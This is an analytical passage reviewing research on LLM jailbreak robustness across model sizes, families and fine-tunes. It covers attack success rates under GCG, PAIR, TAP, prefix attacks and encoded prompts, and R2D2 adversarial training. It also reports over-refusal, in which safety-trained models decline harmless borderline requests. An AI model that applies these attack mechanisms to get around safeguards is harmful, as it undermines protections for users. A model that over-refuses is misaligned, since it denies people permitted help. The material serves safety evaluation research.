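A later version of the survey decides each verdict by nine votes. If the votes were independent and the majority won, a 10% chance of a wrong "unsafe" vote would become a less than 0.1% chance of a wrong "unsafe" verdict. Voting doesn't correct errors that the classifier makes consistently.

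The headline ASR takes each model's worst setting on each dataset and averages the five results. This affects the ranking in several ways:

- The worst setting is usually the stronger prefix attack. For models answering at once, prefix attacks raised the average ASR by 41 points and suffix attacks by 5. The headline therefore mostly measures resistance to someone who can write the start of the reply.
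- Models with two modes had ten chances to do badly and the others had five. A maximum over more settings can only be the same or higher.
- Each dataset has equal weight, so 200 HarmBench requests count as much as 11,573 StrongReject prompts.

### Which families were safest

The three safest families were GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open models), Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3. The three least safe were Seed-OSS from ByteDance, Mistral 7B v0.3, and the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model.

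Some of these rankings depend heavily on the choice of the worst setting. In one comparison, a prefix attack raised the ASR of Seed-OSS 36B from 0.6% to 96.3%. A survey without that attack could have ranked it among the safest models.

Size does not explain the order. GPT-OSS 20B did better than GPT-OSS 120B. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, did better than Seed-OSS 36B and the 106B GLM-4.5-Air, both released about a year later. Gemma 3 12B did better than Qwen3 235B.

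Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability, training data and training methods matter more than scale. The ranking supports the claim about scale, since a model with a twentieth of another's parameters can be safer. It is weaker evidence about training, which they did not measure, and they acknowledge that the developers' safety data, methods and effort are not directly comparable. They show that something other than size accounts for most of the differences, but that could also be pretraining data, architecture or the way a model's thinking mode works.

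### Size within the Huawei families

Seven of the thirteen families appear in only one size. These include Mistral 7B v0.3 and Ministral 3, so the survey has no within-family size comparison for Mistral. For the other six, Li and colleagues plotted ASR against size and described the direction of each trend.

| Family, as they group it | Sizes tested | Larger models were |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12B, 27B | Safer |
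| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | Less safe |
| GPT-OSS | 20B, 120B | Less safe |
| Qwen | 3B to 235B | Less safe |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 7B to 70B | Less safe |

They found no consistent relationship between size and safety, which the evidence supports well. They also said that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most families, but this is based on four families out of five. If size made no difference, at least four of the five would still show the same trend, in one direction or the other, about three times in eight.

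Two of the four are also poor tests of size. The DeepSeek models differ in more than size because some are built on Qwen and others on Llama. For Qwen2.5, the survey includes chat models at 3B and 7B but base models, which have no safety training, at 14B and 32B. If the plot treats all of the Qwen2.5 models as one family, the larger ones would look less safe for a reason unrelated to size.

Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison. The table shows the ASR in percent on the SORRY-Bench prompts for two dense models and one mixture-of-experts model, which has 30B parameters but uses about 3B for each token.

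| Setting | 8B | 32B | 30B, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once, no added attack | 9.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Thinks first, no added attack | 17.0 | 23.3 | 17.1 |
| The same, final answer only | 12.6 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| Thinks first, stronger suffix attack | 17.9 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Thinks first, stronger prefix attack | 36.7 | 39.7 | 35.6 |
| The same, final answer only | 18.7 | 33.1 | 14.3 |

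Whether the 32B model is safer than the 8B model depends on the setting. When both answer immediately, the 32B model's ASR is 2 points lower, but this gap could be due to chance. The 9,236 prompts are only 440 requests in 21 wordings, so the margin of error on the gap is between 0.8 points (if every prompt were independent) and 3.7 points (if only the 440 requests counted).

When the models think first, the larger one's ASR is 6.3 points higher, which is more than even the cautious margin. But the gap in final answers is only 1.3 points. Most of the difference is in the thoughts, where the classifier is least reliable.

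The 32B model's result under the suffix attack looks like an error, so it is not good evidence that the larger model is safer. The attack appears to have cut the model's ASR from 23.3% to 6.2%, and the classifier found unsafe thoughts on 17.9% of prompts without the attack but on none with it. The 6.2% is close to the model's score when it answers immediately, so the model may have skipped its thinking step.

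The clearest gap is in the last row. Under the prefix attack, the three models gave harmful final answers more often as the number of parameters used for each token increased, from 14.3% of the time at 3B to 18.7% at 8B and 33.1% at 32B. A more capable model may be better at continuing a train of thought that someone else began. But this is one attack on one dataset, and Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly on replies from a larger model in the family, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to size.

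The two GPT-OSS models, by contrast, responded almost identically to the prefix attack. On StrongReject, its ASR was 20.5 points higher than the suffix attack's for the 20B model and 20.4 points higher for the 120B model.

Fixed prompts can also make small models look safer than they are, because a model can't comply with an encoded request unless it can decode it. Li and colleagues found that jailbreaks using base64, a standard way of encoding text, multiplied the attack success rate of Qwen3-Next 80B by 4.3. A much smaller model might have failed to read the same prompts and scored as safe.

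### What seven models can show

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried to measure the relationship between model size and attack success rate (ASR) with a single number. They sent the same prompts to seven models of 3B to 14B parameters, three from the Llama line and one each from the Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi lines. The prompts included direct requests, role-play, hypothetical scenarios, attempts to override the model's instructions, and obfuscated text such as ciphers.

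Niloy and Rahaman used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the models' order by size matches their order by ASR, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The correlation was −0.57 (p = 0.18) in the first version of the paper and −0.64 (p = 0.12) in a revised version, which used a judge that reads the content of replies. Larger models tended to have lower ASRs in both versions, but neither correlation was statistically significant, and they concluded that size does not significantly predict robustness.

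Seven models are too few to show whether larger models tend to be safer. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The approximate 95% interval around −0.64 runs from −0.94 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with anything from a very strong tendency for larger models to be safer to a slight tendency for them to be less safe. If the true correlation were −0.64, a study of seven models would detect it only about a third of the time.

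Size and developer change together, so adding more models of the same kind wouldn't separate their effects. For example, the only 14B model is Microsoft's Phi-4, and its low attack success rate could reflect its size or Microsoft's training. The three Llama models don't isolate size either, because each comes from a different release: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

The first version of the paper emphasized those three models. Their ASRs were 18%, 48% and 28%, which Niloy and Rahaman took as direct evidence that alignment training matters more than scale. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same number of parameters, but their ASRs differ by 30 points, well above the 17-point margin for 50 prompts per model.

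But the original judge counted any reply of at least 50 tokens without a refusal phrase as a success. The revised paper warns that this rule counts many confused attempts at decoding as successes, and keeps the results from that rule only for comparison. The new judge ranks Mistral 7B as the most vulnerable model instead of Llama 3.1 8B. It counted 62.3% of obfuscated prompts as successes but put only 7.1% in its "harmful" category. The gap between the two Llama releases was too large to be chance, but much of it may be due to the judge.

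### Successive releases at a similar size

Comparing releases of similar size is still useful because it holds size nearly constant while the training changes. Qwen has better data than Llama for this comparison. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined the 520 AdvBench requests with six published jailbreaks and sent all 3,120 prompts to each model. They report the share of safe replies, converted in the table to an ASR in percent.

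| Model | Direct request | With published jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B Chat | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, answering at once | 1.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking first | 2.7 | 48.0 |

From the first generation to Qwen2.5, the ASR tripled with no change in model size. It then fell by 40 points in Qwen3, which is only slightly larger. Both changes are larger than any gap HarmBench found on standard requests between a 7B model and the next larger model in its family.

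On direct requests, the first three rows differ by only about 5 points, so testing with those alone would have hidden most of this. With the jailbreaks, Qwen3 8B's ASR also doubled when it thought before answering, with the same weights. But developers can train against published jailbreaks, so the improvement from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 may not extend to new ones.

Li and colleagues report that two later Alibaba releases, the July 2025 update of the 30B model and Qwen3-Next from September 2025, were both much safer than Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. Their SORRY-Bench results help separate the effect of size from that of training. The table gives the ASR in percent under the two stronger attacks, with every model thinking before answering.

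| Model | Release | Suffix attack | Prefix attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | April 2025 | 18.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | July 2025 | 3.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | September 2025 | 7.5 | 12.4 |

The July model is the same size as the April one, but its ASR is 15 points lower under the suffix attack and 19 points lower under the prefix attack. Moving to 80B raised one ASR by about 4 points and lowered the other by about the same amount, so most of the improvement came without any increase in size.

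Better safety data may not have caused the improvement. The April model can either think first or answer at once, whereas Alibaba trained the July model only to think first, and that specialization could have helped by itself. It also gives the later models an advantage in the headline ranking, because the prefix attack usually works best when a model answers at once, and the later models never do. The table avoids this problem by comparing all three models in thinking mode.

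The Mistral models differ in both size and training. Li and colleagues write that the ASR of Ministral 3 14B is up to 38.1% lower than that of Mistral 7B v0.3, and a later version of their paper gives 40.2%. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative reductions. If the older model had an ASR of 80%, a drop of 40 percentage points would leave 40%, while a relative drop of 40% would leave 48%.

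Percentage points are more likely, because elsewhere they report both that prefix attacks multiply the ASR by 3.34 on average and that these attacks raise it by 36.3% to 44.6%. Both can be true only if the second range is in percentage points.

Ministral 3 has twice as many parameters as Mistral 7B, so the comparison can't prove that training caused the difference. But doubling the number of parameters has had no consistent effect within other families, and a fall of around 40 points would be exceptionally large. Something else Mistral AI changed is more likely to be the cause. Safety training is the obvious candidate, although the pretraining data and architecture also changed.

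Newer releases aren't always safer, and a family can do well on fixed prompts but badly against an attack that searches for new ones. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma with a method that automatically evolves a varied set of attack prompts. The average ASR over three runs was 45.5% for Gemma 2 and 68.7% for Gemma 3 12B, a significant increase (p = 0.03). The Huawei survey, which used fixed prompts, ranked Gemma 3 among the three safest families.

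## Models built on the same pretrained weights with different fine-tuning

Model families and successive releases differ in pretraining data, architecture and safety training, and any of these could explain a gap in attack success. Comparing chat models fine-tuned from the same base model makes the cause easier to isolate, because the models share the same size, architecture and pretraining. Several groups have fine-tuned chat models from Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B.

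Fine-tuning the same pretrained weights differently can change the attack success rate (ASR) by 60 percentage points or more, while going from 7B to 13B parameters usually changes it by only a few. But a model trained against one kind of attack can remain almost as vulnerable as before to another.

### Three chat models from the Llama 2 weights

Mazeika and colleagues tested three fine-tunes of the Llama 2 base models at both 7B and 13B. The table gives the ASR in percent on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, with the 7B value first. The last column averages all 16 methods, including the direct request.

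| Fine-tune | Safety training | Direct request | TAP | Average of 16 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Several stages, with rounds of manual attacks | 0.0 / 0.5 | 5.5 / 10.5 | 7.0 / 6.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | No separate stage | 21.5 / 13.5 | 67.3 / 71.4 | 53.4 / 45.7 |
| Orca 2 | Not explicitly considered | 41.0 / 44.0 | 74.5 / 75.0 | 56.0 / 51.4 |

At 13B, TAP succeeded about seven times as often against Vicuna and Orca 2 as against Llama 2 Chat. Averaged over the 16 attack methods, Vicuna and Orca 2 had attack success rates 39 to 49 percentage points higher than Llama 2 Chat at the same size. Within each fine-tune, the 7B model's average was only 1 to 8 points higher than the 13B model's.

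Lack of ability is also unlikely to explain why Llama 2 Chat resists attacks, because Vicuna and Orca 2 attempted most of the same requests under TAP using the same pretrained knowledge.

Vicuna and Orca 2 also differ from each other, although neither had a dedicated safety stage. When asked directly, Vicuna 13B complied with 13.5% of the standard requests and Orca 2 13B with 44.0%, a gap well beyond the margin of about 8 points. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, some of which presumably contained refusals that the model learned to copy.

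These refusals gave Vicuna little protection against an attacker who rewrites the request. Under TAP, which rewrites requests automatically, the gap between Vicuna 13B and Orca 2 13B shrank to 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Vicuna kept more of its advantage on contextual requests, which come with a passage to work from. On these, TAP succeeded 66.7% of the time against Vicuna 13B, 81.0% against Orca 2 13B, and 27.0% against Llama 2 13B Chat.

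### Training Mistral 7B against one attack

Zephyr 7B is a fine-tune of the Mistral 7B base model. Its developers trained it to be more helpful but not to avoid harmful output, and it was among the easiest models in HarmBench to attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same base model to resist the GCG attack, using a method they call Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2).

GCG searches for text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a particular opening, one that starts to carry out the request. In adversarial training, the attacks have to keep up with the model as it changes, but preparing one GCG attack from scratch takes 20 minutes. R2D2 avoids this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them gradually. In each of 500 rounds, it does the following:

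1. It picks 8 attacks from the pool at random.
2. It improves each one with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. It updates the model to resist the improved attacks.

Every 50 rounds, it also replaces a fifth of the pool with fresh attacks to keep the pool varied. The 500-round run took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, or 128 processor-hours. It used 4,000 improved attacks, and preparing that many from scratch would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

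The model update minimizes the sum of three penalties, called losses. The notation f(t | x) means the probability that the model begins its reply to attack x with the harmful opening t.

- The "away" loss is −log(1 − f(t | x)). If the model would begin with the harmful opening 90% of the time, the penalty is 2.3. At 1% it is only 0.01.
- The "toward" loss is −log f(r | x), where r is a fixed refusal. It is large when the model is unlikely to refuse and close to zero when refusal is almost certain.
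- The third is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a set of general conversations. It keeps the model useful, since a model could satisfy the other two losses by refusing everything.

The table gives the ASR in percent on the standard requests for Zephyr and for the model trained with R2D2.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | 83.0 | 1.0 |
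| GCG | Adds text found by search | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| Human jailbreaks | Puts it in a fixed template | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| AutoDAN | Puts it in a template that evolves | 97.5 | 10.5 |
| Zero-Shot | Rewrites it without feedback | 79.3 | 1.6 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | Rewrites it, guided by the target's probabilities | 77.0 | 47.0 |
| PAIR | Rewrites it after each reply | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| TAP-Transfer | Reuses rewrites prepared on GPT-4 | 88.4 | 66.8 |
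| TAP | Rewrites it along several lines at once | 83.0 | 76.5 |

The ASR fell under all 16 methods, but by very different amounts. GCG's ASR fell from 90.5% to zero, while TAP's fell by only 6.5 points, within the margin of about 8. Mazeika and colleagues note that the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot. They suggest that developers may have to train against several different attacks at once.

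R2D2 may have taught the model to refuse whenever it recognizes a harmful request, whatever text surrounds it. It stopped nearly all GCG attacks and human-written templates, both of which leave the request in the prompt. The templates look nothing like GCG's gibberish, so unlikeness to GCG can't fully explain why some attacks still work. PAIR and TAP reword the request until the model stops refusing, which could remove what the model had learned to recognize. Zero-Shot also rewords the request, but without feedback on which wording works.

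The away loss also has a gap, because it penalizes only one opening for each attack. It does not penalize a harmful reply that begins differently, for example as a story. These explanations fit the results, but HarmBench did not test them.

The protection was also weaker on contextual requests. The R2D2 model complied with 48% of these when asked directly, compared with 1% of standard requests, and GCG's ASR was 21%, compared with 0% on standard requests. The training also seems to have slightly reduced the model's general ability. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, while Mistral AI's 7B chat model scored 6.5.

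Llama 2 7B Chat and the R2D2 model have opposite weaknesses. GCG succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat 34.5% of the time and TAP 5.5%, whereas the R2D2 model's rates were 0% and 76.5%. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat against attacks written by people, and TAP's prompts are also in ordinary language. Each model was much more resistant to the kind of attack that resembled its training. The two have different base weights, but both have about 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

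### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model easier to attack. In their survey, Li and colleagues found that the Qwen and Llama models DeepSeek distilled from R1, by training them on R1's replies, were consistently less safe than the models they were made from. They argue that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal or constraint during distillation and other post-training, rather than as secondary to general ability.

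The finding fits the idea that models gradually lose their refusals when training doesn't reinforce them, but two features of the survey complicate this interpretation. Its larger Qwen2.5 models are base models, so a distilled model of the same size may have had no safety training to lose. The distilled models also reason before answering, and the survey's scoring penalizes unsafe reasoning, which models that answer immediately don't produce.

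OLMo 2 1B is a cleaner example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the model after each stage of fine-tuning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested all three versions with jailbreak prompts. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, includes most of the safety-specific examples. After that stage, the model failed to refuse 24.8% of the prompts. The rate rose to 38.7% after preference training and to 42.8% after reinforcement learning, which adds no safety data.

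The model also answered a larger share of harmless prompts, up from 55.7% to 70.0%. The later stages therefore seem to have made it more willing to answer in general. This helps users with harmless questions, though it also left the model easier to jailbreak.

Fine-tuning with a safety goal doesn't always make a model harder to jailbreak. Starling 7B is a fine-tune of OpenChat 3.5, and its developers used a reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In HarmBench, Starling had a higher ASR than OpenChat under 13 of the 16 methods. Its ASR was 65.0% on direct requests and 87.5% under TAP, compared with 50.5% and 81.5% for OpenChat, though HarmBench may not have tested the exact version of OpenChat from which Starling started. Perhaps the helpfulness part of the reward outweighed the harmlessness part.

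### How much identically trained models differ

Training involves randomness, so two models trained the same way could still differ in robustness. To measure this, Chang and colleagues started from 1B base models that Ai2 had pretrained on 25 different selections of data. Each selection had three models, which differed only in the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

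Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 chat models, in 75 pairs of "twins" with the same base model. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge decided which replies were refusals. For every possible pair of models, they calculated how closely the non-refusal rates on individual prompts agreed, correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt.

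| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same base model (twins) | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models with the same pretrained weights but different fine-tuning were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts. A new pretraining run noticeably lowered this agreement, and also changing the data lowered it only slightly further. Even repeating a pretraining run from the same seed did not reproduce the pattern of vulnerability, because small numerical differences between runs were enough to lower the correlation to 0.844.

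Chat models trained from the same base model, with only the order of the examples changed, still differ somewhat by chance. When one model failed to refuse a prompt at least 90% of the time, its counterpart did the same in 75% of cases. Sampling noise accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. In only one of 240,825 comparisons, one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. Four such models had overall non-refusal rates between 46.9% and 51.2%.

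A new pretraining run changed which jailbreak templates worked best more than different fine-tuning did. The most effective of 91 templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared pretrained weights, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a model from another pretraining run about a quarter of the time.

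Models of different sizes in a family always come from separate pretraining runs, so the attack that works best should often differ between them, even if size has no effect. This may explain why the two Baichuan 2 models in HarmBench had very different attack success rates under PAIR but similar ones under TAP.

Overall rates vary between runs too. Chang and colleagues estimate that a single model's non-refusal rate has a standard error of 3.4 points when used to estimate the average for models trained on the same pretraining data. The standard error of a difference between two such models is √2 times as large, or 4.9 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 9.5 points. Two models trained on the same data with the same procedure could easily differ by several points, even when tested on thousands of prompts. The usual margin of error doesn't include this variation between runs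 because it is based only on the sample of requests.

The 9.5-point figure comes from 1B models with non-refusal rates around 50%, so it may not apply to larger models or to very robust ones such as Llama 2 Chat. It also depends on the judge, which made many mistakes.

#### The judge's false alarms

WildGuard, an open safety classifier, judged the replies. Two of the researchers labeled 400 replies from the 150 models without seeing WildGuard's verdicts. They labeled 29.7% as non-refusals, while WildGuard classified 54.9% that way. Only about half of the replies WildGuard counted as non-refusals really were (52.8% precision), but it caught nearly all of the real ones (97.7% recall).

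Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%. The 9.5-point margin would shrink to about 5 points if the judge erred equally often on every model, but the audit was too small to show whether it did.

The finding about twins is less sensitive to these errors. Correcting for them reduced the difference in correlation between twins and models from separate runs only from 0.173 to 0.168. The judge could still have exaggerated the difference by making the same mistake on the twins' nearly identical replies, so the researchers labeled another 1,200 replies from four models by hand. With the human labels and no noise correction, the correlation was 0.64 for twins and 0.48 for the other pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference was wide, from 0.04 to 0.29.

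#### The same procedure at three small sizes

Chang and colleagues also applied their safety training to 150M and 300M models pretrained on one of the 25 selections of data. The average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, was 78.4% at 150M, 70.3% at 300M and 49.1% at 1B. With the same data and procedure, the larger models refused more jailbreaks. However, these models are much smaller than the same-family models in HarmBench, and a reply that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing harmful, so the smallest models may not have given the most harmful help.

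### Where refusals come from

These comparisons support an account in which pretraining gives a model the knowledge to carry out a harmful request, fine-tuning teaches it when to refuse, and the number of parameters matters little. Which requests it refuses depends on the fine-tuning examples. Vicuna's examples mostly covered plain requests, Llama 2 Chat's extended to attacks in ordinary language, and R2D2's covered attack text found by search and fixed templates. Later training can weaken refusals if it rewards answering and includes too few examples of refusing harmful requests.

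Refusals don't require dedicated safety training. Mistral AI used no specific safety measures for its 7B chat model, according to Mazeika and colleagues, yet the model failed to comply with 54% of the standard requests when asked directly. Zephyr failed to comply with 17%. Ordinary chat data probably contains enough refusals for a model to learn to refuse. The TAP attack still succeeded against both models about 80% of the time.

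Chang and colleagues also studied how refusals work inside their 1B models. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that is stronger when the model refuses. They raised or lowered this signal in one model while the model was answering. The non-refusal rate was 48.4% with no change, fell to 21.4% when they raised the signal by two standard deviations, and rose to 74.1% when they lowered it by the same amount. This suggests that a jailbreak can work by keeping the signal too weak for the model to refuse.

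They then took the strength of the signal on each prompt from one model and imposed it on a model from another pretraining run. This made the two models agree more on which jailbreaks work, closing about half of the gap with a pair that shares pretrained weights. Much of the difference in which jailbreaks work is therefore due to how strongly each prompt triggers this one signal.

Researchers haven't settled whether the internal structure behind refusals already exists in the base model. If it does, fine-tuning may only connect harmful requests to it. Pretraining also affects which jailbreaks succeed. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from public datasets, models with the same pretrained weights still agreed more than models from separate pretraining runs. The difference in agreement was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before the replacement.

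### What else differs between the fine-tunes

The main objection to these comparisons is that the fine-tunes differ in more than their safety data. Meta, LMSYS and Microsoft used different conversations, training methods and prompt formats on the Llama 2 weights. A default system prompt could also affect the results. The gap of around 60 points under TAP therefore reflects the whole fine-tuning procedure, and HarmBench can't show how much of the gap comes from safety examples.

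But Vicuna and Orca 2 also differ in their general training data and methods, and TAP worked about equally well on both. If such differences had a large effect on their own, TAP's success rates on these two models would probably differ more. Llama 2 Chat differs from both most clearly in its extensive safety training, so that is the most likely cause of the gap. However, a comparison of only three fine-tunes can't rule out some other feature specific to Llama 2 Chat.

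The comparison between Zephyr and R2D2 is closer, because Mazeika and colleagues built on Zephyr's training code. But Zephyr had an additional stage of preference training for helpfulness, which may have made it unusually willing to comply. Mistral AI's own 7B chat model is a useful check, with an ASR of 88.0% under GCG, almost the same as Zephyr's 90.5%, so the extra stage is unlikely to explain why R2D2 reached zero. On direct requests, Mistral's model complied only 46.0% of the time, compared with 83.0% for Zephyr. Zephyr's own training could account for a good part of its 82-point gap with R2D2 on direct requests.

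A stricter test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same conversations, adding safety examples for only one copy, and repeat this at several sizes. This would show how much protection the examples provide and whether larger models get more from them.

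## One training recipe applied at several sizes

Developers come close to isolating the effect of size when they train every size in a family the same way. If the training really is the same, any remaining gap in attack success should come from size or from chance differences between training runs. The best-documented examples are Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 and Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) applied to models with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters.

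The three final Tülu 3 models have average safety scores within 3 points of each other. But developers rarely use exactly the same recipe at every size. Meta found that its 8B Llama 3 model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to become about as safe, and it adjusted the training data for each size. Two models in a family can therefore be equally hard to jailbreak because their developer gave the smaller one more safety training.

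### Llama 2 Chat's training and violation rates

Every size of Llama 2 Chat went through the same stages of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and context distillation. For supervised fine-tuning, Touvron and colleagues told annotators to vary both the topic of their prompts (crime, hateful or harmful behavior, or unqualified advice) and the style of attack, such as role play, a false premise, misspelling or a language other than English. After only a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to collecting annotators' preferences between replies. In context distillation, it kept a reply generated with a safety instruction in the prompt only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the ordinary reply. Without this check, answers that were already good tended to become vague.

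The reinforcement learning step differed by size. A reply received its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. Meta rescaled the score and subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point:

total reward = score − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original ones. Meta set β, the weight of the penalty on drift, to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and to 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. The larger models therefore received half the penalty for the same drift, which left them freer to change. The smaller models were also trained on the 70B model's replies, so training differed even within this family.

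Meta also had more than 350 people attack the models over several months, and it trained later versions on what they found. It measured robustness as the number of prompts per person per hour that produced a violating reply. For the 7B model, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

To compare the finished models, Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, roughly a third of them conversations with several turns. Three people rated each reply from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and Meta counted a reply as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Meta reported that Llama 2 Chat had a low violation rate at all four sizes, comparable to or lower than those of the other models it tested.

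Meta charted the rates by size but gave a number, around 4%, only for the 34B model. At that rate, 2,000 prompts give a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the difference between two sizes, so the test could detect fairly small gaps. Every size ran with the same safety prompt, which makes the sizes comparable with each other. But that prompt may have made them look safer relative to Vicuna, whose prompt asked only for helpful, detailed and polite answers.

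A separate test of toxic text shows how much fine-tuning can reduce earlier differences between models. The table gives the percentage of replies that an automated classifier rated toxic on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language about social groups.

| Model | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 21.25 | 26.10 | 21.19 | 24.60 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

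The base models' ToxiGen scores differed by up to 5 points, with no consistent relation to size, and the chat models' scores hardly differed. But ToxiGen doesn't involve jailbreaks, and a test on which every model scores almost zero can't show whether one model is more robust than another.

### The trade-off between violations and false refusals

Safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Touvron and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning six versions of Llama 2 on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples and different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. Average safety scores rose sharply as they added safety data, while average helpfulness scores stayed level.

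Adding safety data also increased false refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request. These remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 borderline prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". In one example, the model had to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and the user invited her out for a slice. The version trained with all the safety data declined the invitation and objected to the word "abomination".

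*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports this trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. After training with 256 safety examples that contained only a statement of refusal, the model complied with 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 48% of the harmless look-alikes in XSTest. With 2,048 examples, it complied with 1% and 16%. The additional examples reduced compliance with direct harmful requests by only 2 percentage points, but reduced compliance with harmless ones by 32.

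The content of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples gave reasons for refusing without an explicit refusal, the model complied with 71% to 75% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but only 2% to 3% of the AdvBench requests, whether it had 256, 512 or 1,024 examples. Meta similarly found that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity for Llama 3.

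More safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems mixed with varying proportions of safety data. In some cases, raising the proportion of safety data also raised the ASR, possibly because the safety examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model learned those too narrowly. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests, as expected.

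### Why the 8B Llama 3 needed more safety data

Meta tuned Llama 3 on two measures at once: the violation rate, which is how often a reply breaks Meta's safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses a harmless prompt. A model that refuses everything never breaks the policy but is useless, so the two rates have to be read together. For each language or capability, Meta wrote more than 4,000 test prompts, some adversarial and some borderline, such as one asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

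According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta fine-tuned models of different sizes on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and plotted the violation rate and false refusal rate for each mixture. The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the 70B model, and it was harder to get both rates low at once in the 8B model. Meta's explanation is that larger models are better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. A model that distinguishes them poorly has to refuse more of both to reach the same violation rate.

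Meta does not state the proportions, so it is unclear whether the 8B model needed slightly more safety data or several times as much.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) supports the explanation with different models and a different method. It fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models to reflect on whether a request is harmful before deciding whether to answer. After the same training, the larger models within each family made fewer false refusals than the smaller ones. This training was also closer to a fixed recipe than Meta's own, because Meta later tailored the safety data in preference training to each model size.

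Tailoring the training data to each model can hide an effect of size from anyone who tests only the finished models. Suppose that with identical data, an 8B model would violate policy on 10% of adversarial prompts and its 70B sibling on 5%. The developer adds safety data for the 8B model until its rate is also 5%. A benchmark of harmful requests would then show no difference, even though the 8B model needed extra data to reach that rate. The extra data would also make the 8B model refuse more harmless requests, but most jailbreak benchmarks don't include any.

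That possibility weakens the conclusion, drawn from comparisons such as HarmBench, that size has no effect on how easily a model learns to refuse. A user choosing between finished siblings with similar attack success rates can still reasonably ignore size when considering jailbreaks. Meta has described this kind of tailoring for Llama 3, but that doesn't establish that it caused the flat results in the older families that HarmBench covered.

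Meta's published safety results for Llama 3 don't settle whether model size affects jailbreak success. The main violation and false refusal rates cover only the 405B model and come from internal benchmarks that Meta acknowledges outsiders can't reproduce. In one of Meta's cybersecurity tests, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of malicious requests to run code through an attached interpreter, compared with 3.8% for the 70B model. The larger model was clearly less safe on this test, but misuse of a code interpreter is a narrower problem than jailbreaks in general.

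### Tülu 3 at three sizes

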